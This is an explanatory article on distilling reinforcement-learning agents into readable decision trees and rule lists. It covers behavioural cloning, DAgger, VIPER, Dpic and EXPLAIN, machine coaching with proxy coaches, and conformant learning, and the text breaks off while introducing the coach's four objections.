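# Distilling reinforcement-learning policies into interpretable models through coaching and advice

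## The agent, the coach and the readable copy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trying actions and collecting rewards. The trained agent is usually a neural network, whose thousands of numerical parameters are almost no help in understanding why it acts as it does. Researchers therefore use policy distillation, which copies the agent into a simpler model that a person can follow line by line, most often a decision tree or a list of if-then rules.

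The usual way to make a readable copy of an agent is to collect many situations, label each with the action the agent takes there, and fit a simpler model to the labels. A newer method uses a coach, a person or program that watches the copy make decisions and gives advice when it makes a mistake. Nearly all the evidence about trained agents comes from the labelling method. The coaching experiments used artificial rule sets instead of an agent, so their results need to be considered separately.

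### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is CartPole, a simulated cart with a pole balanced on top. At each time step the agent observes the *state*, which here means four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, the pole's angle, and how fast the pole is turning. It then picks one of two *actions*, push left or push right. Every step with the pole upright earns a *reward* of 1, and the episode ends when the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen (Vos and Verwer, 2024, *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*). The usual version also stops after 500 steps, so a perfect score is 500.

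A *policy* maps states to actions, or to probabilities over actions. The *return* is the total reward a policy collects in an episode. It is usually discounted, as in r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Vos and Verwer trained with γ = 0.99 but reported undiscounted totals, so a CartPole score is the number of steps the episode lasted.

*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) defines the *action value* Q(s, a) as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Suppose the pole is tipping to the left. A push to the left saves it, and the policy then keeps it up for a full 500 steps, so with γ = 0.99 that action is worth about 99. A push to the right makes the pole fall within ten steps and is worth about 9.6. When the pole is upright and nearly still, the policy can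 recover from either push, and both are worth about 99. The gap between action values therefore measures how much return a mistake loses in a given state. VIPER, a well-known copying method, uses a gap of this kind to decide which examples matter most. Dispoto and colleagues give the example of a trader whose decision to buy makes little difference to profit at most moments. A simple copy has to get the decision right at the few moments when prices move sharply.

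### Trees, forests and rules

A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no tests. The reader starts at the top, compares the state with the test there, follows the matching branch, and repeats until a branch ends in a leaf, which gives the action. Vos and Verwer got near-optimal CartPole play from a tree with only four leaves, and hence three tests. Here is a tree of that size, with two degrees as an illustrative threshold:

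```
if the pole is turning left:
    if it leans more than 2° to the right:   push right
    otherwise:                               push left
otherwise:
    if it leans more than 2° to the left:    push left
    otherwise:                               push right
```

Pushing the cart left swings the pole right, and vice versa. So this policy counters the pole's rotation while the pole is close to upright, and drives the cart back under the pole once it leans too far.

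The same policy fits in a list of prioritised rules, in which a lower line outranks a higher one:

```
R1:  turning left                         implies  push left
R2:  not turning left                     implies  push right
R3:  leaning more than 2° to the right    implies  push right
R4:  leaning more than 2° to the left     implies  push left
```

When the pole leans three degrees to the right while turning left, R1 and R3 both apply but conflict. R3 has priority, so the cart goes right, as it does in the tree.

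*Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019) gives the formal version. A literal is a basic statement or its negation. A rule's body is a finite conjunction of literals, and its head is a single literal. Two rules conflict if their heads contradict each other. The priority relation ranks only conflicting pairs, so R1 and R4, which recommend the same push, need no ranking.

A tree always gives a decision because every state reaches a leaf, but a list of rules can leave some states uncovered. If R2 were removed, a pole that is upright and turning right would match no rule, and the model would abstain, meaning that it gives no decision. Readers also can't rely on R1 without checking the rules that outrank it, which is easy to miss because R1 looks complete on its own. However, adding an exception to the list takes only one extra line, while a tree may need the same test in several branches.

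Trees are "often considered the most interpretable model class", according to *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025), but that reputation applies to small trees. The standard software grows a tree greedily. It finds the single test that best separates the labelled examples, splits them, and repeats this on each part. Without a set limit, it keeps splitting well after the splits stop being useful. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, allowed up to 1,024 leaves and found that the CartPole tree grew far larger than the task required. They then pruned it, and one late step cut it from eight leaves to six with no loss of performance. They measure readability by the number of leaves, but concede that this is only a proxy and that a larger tree with clearly understandable tests could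 be easier to read than a smaller one.

Harder tasks need bigger trees. When the pole starts below the cart, Vos and Verwer needed at least 64 leaves for near-optimal play. They said even a smaller tree for this task might be too large to interpret exactly, though its parts still made sense. More expressive tests can keep trees smaller. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) allows tests on the difference between two quantities, such as a player's current and previous positions. In its experiments on Atari video games, no tree restricted to one quantity per test came close to the agent's score.

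A random forest is a collection of trees that decide by vote, each grown on a different random part of the data. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reports a comparison in a car-racing simulator where forests performed and generalised better than single trees but were harder to read. To explain one decision, a reader has to trace a path through every tree and count the votes.

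### Why copy, and why not just train a tree

One reason to want a readable policy is that people can inspect it. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained a tree to cross a small grid containing lava, with the goal always in the same corner. The tree solved the task every time, but reading it showed that it had learned to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall, and to avoid lava. It had not learned to look for the goal, and the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Neural networks failed in the same way, but reading them would not have revealed the problem beforehand.

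Another reason to use trees is that people can edit them. Kohler and colleagues turn the finished tree into a short Python program of if-else statements, which an expert can read and correct by hand. Trees also suit formal verification. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) copied neural policies into trees for this purpose, though few people would read through these trees because they have about 1,800 leaves per agent.

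Marton and colleagues trained the lava tree directly on reward instead of copying another policy. This is the main alternative to distillation. It is awkward because the usual training methods improve a model through many tiny adjustments, while a tree's tests send each state one way or the other with nothing in between. Vos and Verwer avoid this problem by fitting a new tree in each round, aiming for slightly better action probabilities than the last tree's. Marton and colleagues keep one tree, round its tests to hard yes-or-no answers when it acts, and ignore the rounding when they compute the adjustments.

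On scores alone, training a tree directly can look better than copying one from a neural network. In experiments by Marton and colleagues, the directly trained tree and the network both reached 500 on CartPole, while trees copied from a network reached 446 with five levels of tests and 476 with eight. On a pendulum task, where scores closer to zero are better, the network scored −191, the direct tree −323, and the five- and eight-level copies −1,251 and −854. Marton and colleagues call this drop from network to copy "information loss", but it is not inevitable. On a task of driving a car out of a valley, the copies scored slightly above the direct tree. Ringer and Tokic, who allowed their trees many more leaves, got a CartPole copy that averaged 488 against its teacher's 500.

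The quality of the teacher also matters. Vos and Verwer compared trees with at most 16 leaves on CartPole. Direct training scored 494 and a VIPER copy scored 367, but the network that VIPER copied scored only 306. When the teacher was good, copying often scored higher than direct training.

These comparisons leave out the purpose of a copy. A tree trained on reward may be an excellent controller, but it doesn't show how an existing neural network behaves. *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts* (2020) gives the example of a simple policy that might have to crawl where a network would run. If the goal is a readable robot, it makes sense to train the crawler, but a description of crawling doesn't help someone who wants to know what their running robot will do. Dispoto and colleagues explicitly choose the second goal, looking for the simple policy most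 similar to the expert, with similar performance, rather than the best simple policy available. A directly trained tree is judged by its return, while a copy has to agree with its original and also needs a good return if it is going to replace the original in use.

### Target, coach and learner

The *target policy* is the decision rule someone wants to copy. The *learner* is the readable model being trained. The *coach* sees the learner's decision and replies with *advice*. Papers on reinforcement learning often call the target a teacher, an expert or an oracle. In ordinary distillation, the agent also acts as the coach, because it only has to supply an action for each state.

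Machine coaching gives the coach more to do. Michael imagines a phone assistant that silences a call during a work meeting. The user asks why, the assistant lists the rules it applied, and the user replies that calls from a spouse should be allowed to interrupt. The assistant then adds this as a new rule that takes priority over those it applied. A system that learned only from the user's behaviour would need several such calls before it changed anything, and it could learn the wrong rule. If the spouse called only at night during a trip abroad, the data would equally support allowing all calls at night.

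The idea of improving a program by telling it things is old. In 1959 John McCarthy published a proposal for an "Advice Taker", a program that would draw conclusions from sentences in a formal language and act on them. In an MIT progress report, McCarthy and Minsky described it as a way to instruct a computer with declarative sentences as well as commands. Michael presents machine coaching as a way to build such a machine.

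The experiments come from *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches* (Markos, Thoma and Michael, 2022). A human coach cannot write out the complete policy in their head, so there is nothing to score the learner against. Markos and colleagues therefore generated rule sets as hidden targets and replaced the human with a *proxy coach*, a program that has access to the target only through labelled examples. Two of their four coaches fit a single decision tree to those examples. The third fits a forest of 20 trees, each on a random tenth of the data, and the fourth searches the examples directly for useful advice.

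This is where readers of both literatures can go wrong, because the tree has changed places:

| | Copying a trained agent | The coaching experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy | A trained agent, usually a neural network | A hidden set of prioritised rules |
| Coach | Usually the agent itself | A program using a tree, a forest or the examples |
| Advice | An action for one state | A rule giving conditions for a decision |
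| Learner | Usually a decision tree | A list of prioritised rules |

The tree is the finished product in the left-hand column, but in the right-hand column it is a source of advice and the finished product is a list of rules. In an example from Markos and colleagues, a learner must decide whether a penguin can fly. The learner answers yes, using the rule that birds fly. The coach replies that being a penguin implies not flying, and the learner adds this rule above the old one. A coach whose tree comes from a sample of examples can be wrong about the target, so the experimenters also scored the learner against the coach's model, a measure they call conformance.

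The word "policy" also changes meaning between the columns. In machine coaching it means only a set of prioritised rules. Michael lets rules build on one another's conclusions, so "today is Tuesday" can lead to "at work" and then to "do not interrupt". Markos and colleagues don't allow this chaining, so each of their rules goes straight from a list of true-or-false facts to one yes-or-no output. There are no rewards, and the situations do not form a sequence. They drew each one at random, so a wrong answer about one penguin had no effect on which bird came next. In CartPole, however, a wrong push changes the next state, and a few in a row can tip the pole to angles that a good agent would rarely have met and that may be missing from a table of its past actions.

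## Training a tree on the states it will meet

Researchers call plain copying by labels *behavioural cloning*. It treats a reinforcement-learning problem as ordinary classification, so it assumes that future inputs will resemble the training data. That is reasonable for a model that sorts photographs of cats and dogs, because its earlier answers don't affect which photographs come next. The assumption fails in CartPole, where the tree's own pushes affect later states.

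### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give two bounds on the damage. An episode has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost, so lower is better. Suppose the copy disagrees with the agent in a fraction ε of the states that the agent visits. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(agent) + T²ε

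The bound grows with T² because the copy can make its first mistake at any of the T steps, and may then incur the full cost at every remaining step, in states that the training data never covered. With 500 steps and one error per thousand states, the bound allows an extra cost of 250 out of a possible 500. This is a worst case, but in some problems the cost of cloning does grow with T².

Now let ε be the error rate in the states that the copy itself visits. The bound becomes

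J(copy) ≤ J(agent) + uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the agent takes over straight afterwards. If the agent can always repair a mistake at a cost of 5, the same error rate adds at most 2.5. But if one bad push dooms the pole, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is no better than the first.

### DAgger

To get a low error rate in the copy's own states, it helps to train on them. Ross and colleagues' algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), does this as follows:

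1. Run the agent, label each state with its action, and fit a first copy.
2. Run the copy and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Look up what the agent would have done in each of these states.
4. Add the new pairs to the old ones and fit a new copy to the whole collection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds and keep the copy that does best in validation.

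In step 2, the copy stays in control and the agent only supplies labels. In another version, the agent takes over at random for some of the time steps, less often in each round. This stops the inaccurate early copies from filling the data with states that later copies never reach.

The analysis treats the rounds as online learning, in which a learner commits to a policy in each round and then finds out its loss. *Regret* is the learner's total loss minus that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. If the average regret per round shrinks to zero, at least one of the copies satisfies J(copy) ≤ J(agent) + uTε_N + O(1), where ε_N is the average error of the best available policy on the states from all N rounds.

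This guarantee requires the agent to be available to label any state the copy reaches, and the number of rounds to grow roughly with uT, or with u²T² if each round contains only a few runs. The loss must also be strongly convex, meaning that it forms a single curved bowl as the model's parameters vary. A decision tree doesn't meet this condition, because its errors change in jumps as a threshold moves. The proof therefore doesn't cover trees, though DAgger is still a sensible way to train them.

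Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear models instead of trees. In a kart-racing game, the model steered from small images of the track, and a human player supplied the labels. Cloning didn't improve with more laps, because the player's laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of recovering from a mistake. The model trained with DAgger almost never fell off the track after five rounds of training, and never after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles because its data didn't include that position. The player trained with DAgger reached the same position in its own runs and learned to get out of it. It covered about 3,000 units in stages that averaged a little over 4,200. The benefit was smaller in a handwriting task, where the only input that depended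 on the model's earlier output was its guess at the previous letter. Accuracy rose from 83.6% with cloning to 85.5% with DAgger.

DAgger can also produce a poor tree soon after a good one. The bachelor's thesis *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* (Cichocki, 2025) used it to copy a neural network that balances a pole by choosing a force of any size. One tree kept the pole up for all 10,000 steps. Another, from a few rounds later, lasted only 597, even though it looked almost the same and fitted its training data about as well. The good tree had never let the pole come close to falling, so its runs filled the data with easy states, and the later tree got the rare dangerous states wrong. Once that tree started dropping the pole, dangerous states came back into the data and the score recovered. These dips happen because the fitting procedure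 treats all states as equally important, but they don't spoil the final result, since DAgger keeps the best tree.

### VIPER and the mistakes that matter

Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, dealt with this in VIPER, which adds information about the stakes to DAgger. Many agents estimate an action value Q(s, a) for every action, as well as choosing one. Let V(s) be the expected return from state s when the agent acts for itself. VIPER gives each state the weight

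w(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

VIPER weights each state by the most return that a single wrong action can lose there. The weight is based on the fact that the total return a copy loses equals the sum of V(s) − Q(s, copy's action) over the states the copy visits. Q assumes that the agent takes over after the action, so each term counts the effect of one mistake and nothing is counted twice. VIPER replaces the copy's action with the worst possible one, which gives an upper limit on the loss in each state. This limit can be computed before the tree exists.

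VIPER adds one step to DAgger's training loop. Before fitting each tree, it draws a new sample from the pooled data, choosing states with probability proportional to their weight. Standard tree-growing software can then run unchanged, since the important states appear more often in the sample. For an agent that has action probabilities but no action values, VIPER uses the log probability as Q, so an action the agent almost never takes counts as very bad.

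In an invented example, a delivery robot can drive fast or slow, and its only input is the distance to its destination. It passes an open stretch, then a road crossing, then another open stretch. The tree is limited to one test.

| State | Recorded decisions | Agent's action | Q(fast) | Q(slow) | Weight | Decisions × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | 50 | fast | 10 | 9 | 1 | 50 |
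| At the crossing | 10 | slow | −10 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| After the crossing | 40 | fast | 10 | 9 | 1 | 40 |

Without weights, the best tree drives fast everywhere, because "fast" is the majority label on both sides wherever the tree splits. It matches 90 of the 100 labels. With weights, the ten decisions at the crossing outweigh all the others combined. The best tree now splits before the crossing, driving fast until then and slowly from there on. It matches only 60 labels, because it also drives slowly after the crossing. But its mistakes on the recorded states have a total weight of 40 × 1 = 40, while the first tree's have a total weight of 10 × 20 = 200.

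Bastani and colleagues reported that VIPER produced much smaller trees than plain DAgger. Their agent played the video game Pong from screen images and always got the maximum score of 21, while the trees used seven numbers describing the ball and paddle. The smallest VIPER tree that matched the agent's score had 769 nodes, counting tests and leaves, while DAgger needed 7,967. For a score of 20, the figures were 127 and 3,459. In a version of CartPole where the cart also had to move right, a tree with a single test got a perfect score. The policy for a simulated running robot was much harder to copy with a small tree. A tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014, compared with the network's 4,189.

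These results made VIPER the standard baseline for later work, but its trees were meant for automatic verification, and few people would read one with 769 nodes. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argued that VIPER's trees did not achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance.

Bastani and colleagues also proved a bound for the weighted loss, J(copy) ≤ J(agent) + Tε_N plus a small term, with no factor of u. The weights inside ε_N now account for how bad each mistake is, so the bound is better than DAgger's only if the copy is accurate in the critical states. The bound also relies on convexity, so they describe the version that grows trees as a heuristic.

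### When the learner is too simple

ε_N is the error of the *best* policy that the learner can represent, so more rounds of training can't reduce it below a certain level. If no tree of the permitted size behaves like the agent, then the copy will be wrong somewhere. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this criticism of VIPER: when a tree approximates the expert poorly, the resulting policy performs poorly. Cichocki found an example in Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The network scored 3,766, trees with fewer than 50 leaves stayed below 1,000, and even a tree with a thousand leaves reached only about 3,000. The pole task needed just 12 leaves.

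A policy can agree with the agent at almost every step and still perform badly. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor with a reward at the right-hand end and a slightly larger one behind a door near the left-hand end. The agent starts in the middle, walks left and takes the door. Suppose the learner can represent only two policies, "always left" and "always right". The first agrees with the agent at every step except the door, walks past it, and earns nothing. The second disagrees almost everywhere but earns nearly the full reward. Training on unweighted labels therefore favours "always left", whereas training with the value-based loss favours "always right".

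The second choice is better for a robot that has to collect the reward, but it describes the agent very poorly, because a reader would expect the agent to walk the other way. The weighted tree in the delivery example has a milder form of the same problem. Weighting uses a small tree's limited capacity to preserve return, which can reduce fidelity, the share of states in which the copy picks the agent's action.

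#### Labels that the learner can use

He, Daumé and Eisner, in *Imitation Learning by Coaching* (2012), changed the labels instead of the weights. If the agent's action is too hard for the learner to imitate, a coach suggests one that is nearly as good and easier to learn. As *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) gives the formula, the coach in round i picks the action that maximises

λᵢ · score(s, a) − C(s, a)

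The score measures how strongly the current learner favours action a in state s, and C is the action's cost according to the expert. He et al. call the action the coach chooses a *hope action*. Suppose three actions have costs of 0, 1 and 10, and the learner scores them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. With λ = 2, the totals are 0.2, 0.6 and −8.2, so the coach recommends the second action. It is slightly worse than the expert's choice, the first action, but the learner scores it much higher. The third action has the highest score, but its cost is too high for the coach to recommend it. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.1, −0.2 and −9.1, so the coach recommends the first action. Reducing λ over the rounds therefore moves the labels gradually towards the expert's.

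The training loop is the same as DAgger's, except that the coach's action replaces the expert's. He and colleagues proved, by a similar reduction to online learning, that coaching *can* yield a lower regret bound than labels from the expert. The *Global overview* summarises the guarantee as "linear regret". This presumably refers to growth with episode length, because if regret grew linearly with the number of training rounds, the learner's average regret per round would not approach zero.

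The experiments tested coaching on choosing which features to use to classify each example, when every feature has a cost and the user sets the trade-off between cost and accuracy. On standard public datasets, coaching beat earlier imitation-learning methods and two methods that pick one fixed set of features. These results are encouraging evidence that easier labels help, but the task is quite different from copying a game-playing agent into a tree. Unlike DAgger's expert, this coach also takes the learner's current preferences into account, but its advice is still a single action without a reason.

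Another way to make labels easier to learn is to accept more than one per state. In many states, two actions are about equally good, and if only one is labeled correct, the learner has to reproduce an arbitrary choice. Youri Coppens and colleagues extended CN2, an older algorithm for learning if-then rules, so that each example can carry a set of near-optimal actions. A rule counts as correct if it recommends any action in the set, so the policy needs fewer rules. They applied the method to an agent playing a Mario game.

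In the delivery example, suppose an action is acceptable if its value is within 1 of the best. "Slow" is then acceptable in all three states, so the rule "always drive slowly" gets every example right. This rule loses a total of 90 in value over the recorded decisions, which is less than driving fast everywhere but more than the weighted tree's 40. It also doesn't show that the agent treats the crossing differently. Small losses can also add up over an episode, so Coppens and colleagues added a second stage that adjusts the rules according to how well they perform in the environment.

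### Fitting the tree to values

VIPER's weight depends on the worst action in a state, even if the tree would never choose it. Suppose the delivery robot could also reverse, with a value of −10 everywhere. Every state would then have a weight of 20, so the weighting would have no effect and the best tree would again have the robot drive fast over the crossing. Training needs to use the loss in value from each action, which is 1 for driving slowly on an open stretch and 20 for driving fast over the crossing.

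*Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses this information. Its algorithm, Dpic, uses the *advantage* A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is zero for the agent's own action if the agent always takes it, and normally negative for a worse one. A tree's loss is the sum of −A(s, tree's action) over the recorded states. With reversing allowed, the tree that slows down from the crossing onwards still has a loss of 40 and the one that always drives fast still has a loss of 200, so Dpic keeps the useful split.

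If the same action has the lowest cost on both sides of every possible split, no split reduces the cost, and the algorithm has no basis for choosing one by this measure. Dpic therefore uses entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set is, to measure how unevenly the costs are spread over the actions, so a split can score well before it changes any decision.

Drift is a more serious difficulty. Dpic uses only states from the agent's own runs, but the loss in return depends on the states that the tree visits. Li and colleagues justify this for the case of unlimited data and a tree of unlimited size, which would behave almost exactly like the agent. A readable tree is small, so they offer a second version that adds a penalty, α, each time the tree's action differs from the agent's. The penalty keeps the tree's behavior closer to the agent's, and so keeps the states it visits closer to those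 in the data.

In the experiments, this penalty made a large difference for small trees. On CartPole, where a perfect score was 200, trees with at most three nodes averaged 17.8 with pure Dpic and 175.7 with behavioural cloning. Adding the penalty raised Dpic's average to 175.7, and adding VIPER's resampling as well raised it to 189.7. With 31 nodes, pure Dpic scored highest, at 199.2.

Across three control tasks and six tree sizes, a version of Dpic scored best in 15 of 18 cases. This count slightly favours Dpic, because it compares the best of four versions with three rivals, and Li and colleagues chose α based on the returns. In a commercial fighting game, the penalised version scored 195 against 188 for cloning, with standard deviations of 12 and 19. The advantage in a driving simulator was also small compared with the variation.

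Li and colleagues object, with good reason, that DAgger and VIPER train the tree on states it reaches by mistake, which may never arise when the agent is in control. These states affect the shape of the tree, so a person reading it may be studying rules for situations the agent never gets into. In Pong, with trees limited to a size of 80, Dpic performed about as well as VIPER and stayed much closer to the agent's usual states. A statistical distance between the states visited by tree and agent was 0.087 for Dpic and 0.345 for VIPER. But a tree can stay close to the agent's usual states and still lose badly. A version of VIPER trained only on the agent's runs stayed about as close as Dpic and scored −7.6, against 21 for the full version.

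EXPLAIN, the algorithm from Dispoto and colleagues, combines the same two ingredients in a different readable model, a linear policy, which gives each action a weighted sum of the state's features and turns the sums into probabilities. It also works from a fixed set of the agent's runs, without querying the agent further. Each training step adjusts the weights to make actions with a high advantage more probable and to bring the policy's action probabilities closer to the agent's. A parameter η sets the strength of the second adjustment.

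Dispoto and colleagues derive both parts of the objective from a lower bound on the copy's performance. The bound subtracts γ/(2(1 − γ)³) times the squared distance between the two policies, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, this multiplier is 495,000, while the largest possible difference in return is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The bound is therefore uninformative unless the squared distance is below about 0.0002, and two deterministic policies that differ in a single state are much further apart than that. The bound explains the form of the objective but gives no useful guarantee for a simple copy. In practice, η is a setting to tune, and the pole experiments used 0.01.

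The pole task had 100 possible actions, many of which applied nearly the same force. Cloning alone came close to the expert. With data from three to ten expert runs, the advantage term raised the average score and made it vary less across six random seeds. The term wasn't needed in a task of driving a car out of a valley with 50 actions, where small errors matter less. In a financial trading task, the copy's weights revealed a simple rule: buy when the best bid is for a larger quantity than the best offer, and sell when it is smaller. The rule was profitable in a simulation without transaction costs. The results are promising for cases where the agent can no longer be queried, though a linear policy can't express an exception as easily as a tree can.

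### What an expert outside the class can offer

A policy class is the set of policies a learner can represent, such as all trees with at most 16 leaves. A problem is *realisable* if the class contains the target policy. Copying a large network into a small tree is usually not realisable, and the theory is much less favourable for such problems.

*On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022) studies learners that must choose one policy from a fixed class in each round, as DAgger does when it fits one tree at a time. Li and Zhang construct problems with episodes of only three steps in which any such learner's regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average loss never converges to that of the best policy in the class. They avoid this by letting the learner mix several policies. This works well for performance, but a mixture of many trees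 loses much of the readability that was the reason for using a tree.

Access to the expert's action values doesn't remove the difficulty either. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Gene Li's doctoral thesis (2025), considers a learner that can ask for the expert's exact value for any action in any state. If the expert belongs to the learner's policy class, the existing algorithm AggreVaTe finds a nearly optimal policy from a number of runs that grows with the logarithm of the number of policies in the class, which is about 14 for a million policies. If the expert is outside the class, some problems require a number of queries that grows with the number of policies itself.

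The exact assumptions of this negative result are as follows:

- An episode has H steps, there are two actions, and the number of states is of the order of 2^H.
- The class contains C policies, where C can be any number up to 2^H. Its *spanning capacity*, a measure of how many different situations its policies can reach between them, is also C.
- The expert is optimal but lies outside the class.
- The learner can sample the result of any action in any state, and can separately ask for the expert's exact values.
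- The learner has to find a policy whose expected return is within 1/4 of the best possible, which is 1.

Any algorithm that succeeds on this whole family of problems must query either the environment or the expert a number of times proportional to C. Gene Li states the theorem informally and sketches the proof.

The construction is a branching tree of states. Each policy in the class follows a fixed sequence of actions, and one hidden sequence leads to a reward of 1. The expert can also earn this reward from any of an enormous number of final states, because it knows the right action in each. Every early action can therefore still lead to a return of 1, so the expert's values for those actions are all equal and don't help the learner find the hidden sequence. The learner must either test the sequences one by one or learn the right action for a huge number of final states. Yet the best policy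 in the class is just as good as the expert, and differs from it only in states that the policy never visits.

This result applies to DAgger and VIPER when they copy an agent into a class of models too small to represent it. They have less access to the environment than the theorem allows, because they can only run policies from the start of an episode. So neither method, nor any improvement with the same access, can guarantee a nearly optimal copy from a modest number of queries in every such problem. EXPLAIN and Dpic have even less information, because they work from recorded runs.

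The theorem is less useful for predicting whether these methods will work on a particular task, because it covers one specially built family of problems whose early action values are completely uninformative. In CartPole and Pong, the values differ sharply between good and bad actions, and VIPER benefits from this. The theorem is also about return, not how accurately a copy describes the agent.

It also doesn't contradict DAgger's bound, which includes a term, ε_N, for how much the actions of the best policy in the class differ from the expert's. It rules out a guarantee that depends only on how much less *return* that class's best policy earns than the expert. Gene Li cites a more positive result for learning from recorded expert runs, in which the copy's loss depends on how closely some policy in the class can reproduce the expert's whole trajectories, plus an error that shrinks as the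 number of runs grows. A small tree can therefore be learned with a guarantee if it behaves almost exactly like the agent, but one that earns the same reward in a completely different way may be very hard to find by watching the agent.

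## Learning from a coach's objections

DAgger, VIPER and the coach designed by He and colleagues all teach through actions, so the learner has to work out when each action is right. In machine coaching, the coach gives a rule that states both the action and when it is right. Michael introduced the method in *The Advice Taker 2.0* (2017) and published a fuller theory two years later.

Other researchers had already added reasons to training data. In argumentation-based machine learning, each example comes with a label and an argument for that label, and a related method gives a reinforcement-learning agent conditions for taking particular actions. *Abduction and Argumentation for Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts these methods with coaching. Their arguments are available from the start, whereas a coach responds to the learner's explanation of a decision it has made, so the coach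 doesn't have to think of every relevant rule in advance.

### One round of coaching

A round has four steps:

1. The learner receives a situation, described by a set of facts.
2. It makes a decision and lists the rules behind it.
3. The coach either accepts this answer or objects to it with a rule.
4. The learner adds the coach's rule and ranks it above any existing rules that conflict with it.

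Suppose the learner starts with no rules and has to decide whether animals can fly. Its first example is a sparrow, described only as a bird, and it abstains. The coach replies that birds fly. When the learner then predicts that a penguin flies, the coach supplies a rule that penguins don't fly, which goes above the rule about birds. The learner now gets both animals right and can explain why.

It would take many labels to make the same correction. If the description also contained ten unrelated true-or-false facts, such as whether the animal is asleep, a penguin could be described in 1,024 ways. Each label covers one of these descriptions without showing which facts mattered, whereas the coach's rule covers all of them.

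The coach can also object to the reasons for a correct decision, whereas a label can only correct the decision itself. A learner might say that a penguin can't fly because it is black and white, and would then wrongly conclude that a magpie can't fly either. In a later article for ERCIM News, Michael distinguishes *functional validity*, meaning that the decision is right, from *structural validity*, meaning that the reasons are right.

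Some advice adds a missing step to the learner's reasoning without overruling anything. In another of Michael's examples, a phone rings loudly while its user is abroad on a work trip at the weekend. The assistant explains that it had information about the trip but couldn't conclude from it that the user was at work. The user replies that being abroad on a work trip counts as being at work. This new rule lets the assistant apply its existing rule to lower the volume at work.

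### Learning to avoid objections

Michael represents the coach as a *feedback function*, f(x, y), where x is the input and y is the learner's output. The function returns either a piece of advice or a special "no advice" reply. Every input must have at least one output that gets "no advice", since otherwise the learner could never satisfy the coach.

A *hypothesis*, h, is the learner's current method of turning inputs into outputs. Let D be the probability distribution that the inputs come from. The hypothesis is *(1 − ε)-approximately conformant* if

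Pr[f(x, h(x)) ≠ "no advice"] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

With ε = 0.05, the coach would object to at most 5% of the learner's answers.

A *conformant learner* is an algorithm that can reach this standard for any coach in a given class. In each round it draws an input from D or chooses one itself, gives an output, and receives the coach's feedback. The definition requires the following:

- The algorithm works for every distribution D, every feedback function in the class, and every choice of ε and δ above 0 and up to 1.
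- With probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a (1 − ε)-approximately conformant hypothesis.
- It finishes within a time g(1/δ, 1/ε, n, s), where n is the size of the inputs and s is the size of the feedback function's description.

The learner is *efficient* if g is a polynomial. Halving ε or doubling the number of rules the coach has may then multiply the training time, but can't make it grow exponentially.

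This definition adapts *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant proposed in 1984. A PAC learner receives labelled examples and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis that gives the wrong label with probability at most ε. The conformant learner must meet the same δ and ε, but ε limits the probability of an objection instead of a wrong label. The coach can object without naming the right answer, and the learner doesn't have to predict what the coach would say.

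A PAC learner is judged against an external standard of correctness, while a conformant learner has to give explanations that a particular person accepts. The two standards can differ in either direction. Michael gives the example of a user who agrees to turn off their phone at night but isn't convinced by the reason offered, that it will reduce their carbon footprint. Another user refuses to ignore a message from their spouse until the assistant explains that a virus is sending fake messages to steal data.

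If the coach's only advice is the correct label, conformant learning reduces to PAC learning. Michael also argues that richer advice lets a machine learn strictly more than it could from labels alone, but doesn't compare the two systematically. The claim is plausible because a coach can name an intermediate conclusion, such as "at work", that never appears in a label.

### The four objections

The theory must define precisely what the coach objects to. In Michael's protocol, the learner's output is the set of rules behind its decision. An *argument* is a minimal set of facts and rules that leads to a conclusion. One argument *attacks* another if it contradicts one of the other's conclusions, unless the rule behind that conclusion has priority over the attacker's last rule. Observed facts override any rule.

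The learner first accepts every argument that nothing attacks and rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks. It repeats this with the remaining arguments until nothing changes. The accepted arguments form the *grounded model*. In the penguin example, the penguin rule attacks the bird rule but not the other way round, so the learner accepts the penguin rule and rejects the bird rule.

Arguments can far outnumber rules. If a chain of reasoning has ten steps and two rules can justify each step, 20 rules produce 1,024 arguments for the final conclusion. The learner therefore reports only the rules that appear in its accepted arguments. Michael proves that this list is enough to recover the arguments, and that a program can compute the list in polynomial time.

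The coach can make four objections. In the examples, the coach believes that birds fly and that penguins, as an exception, do not.

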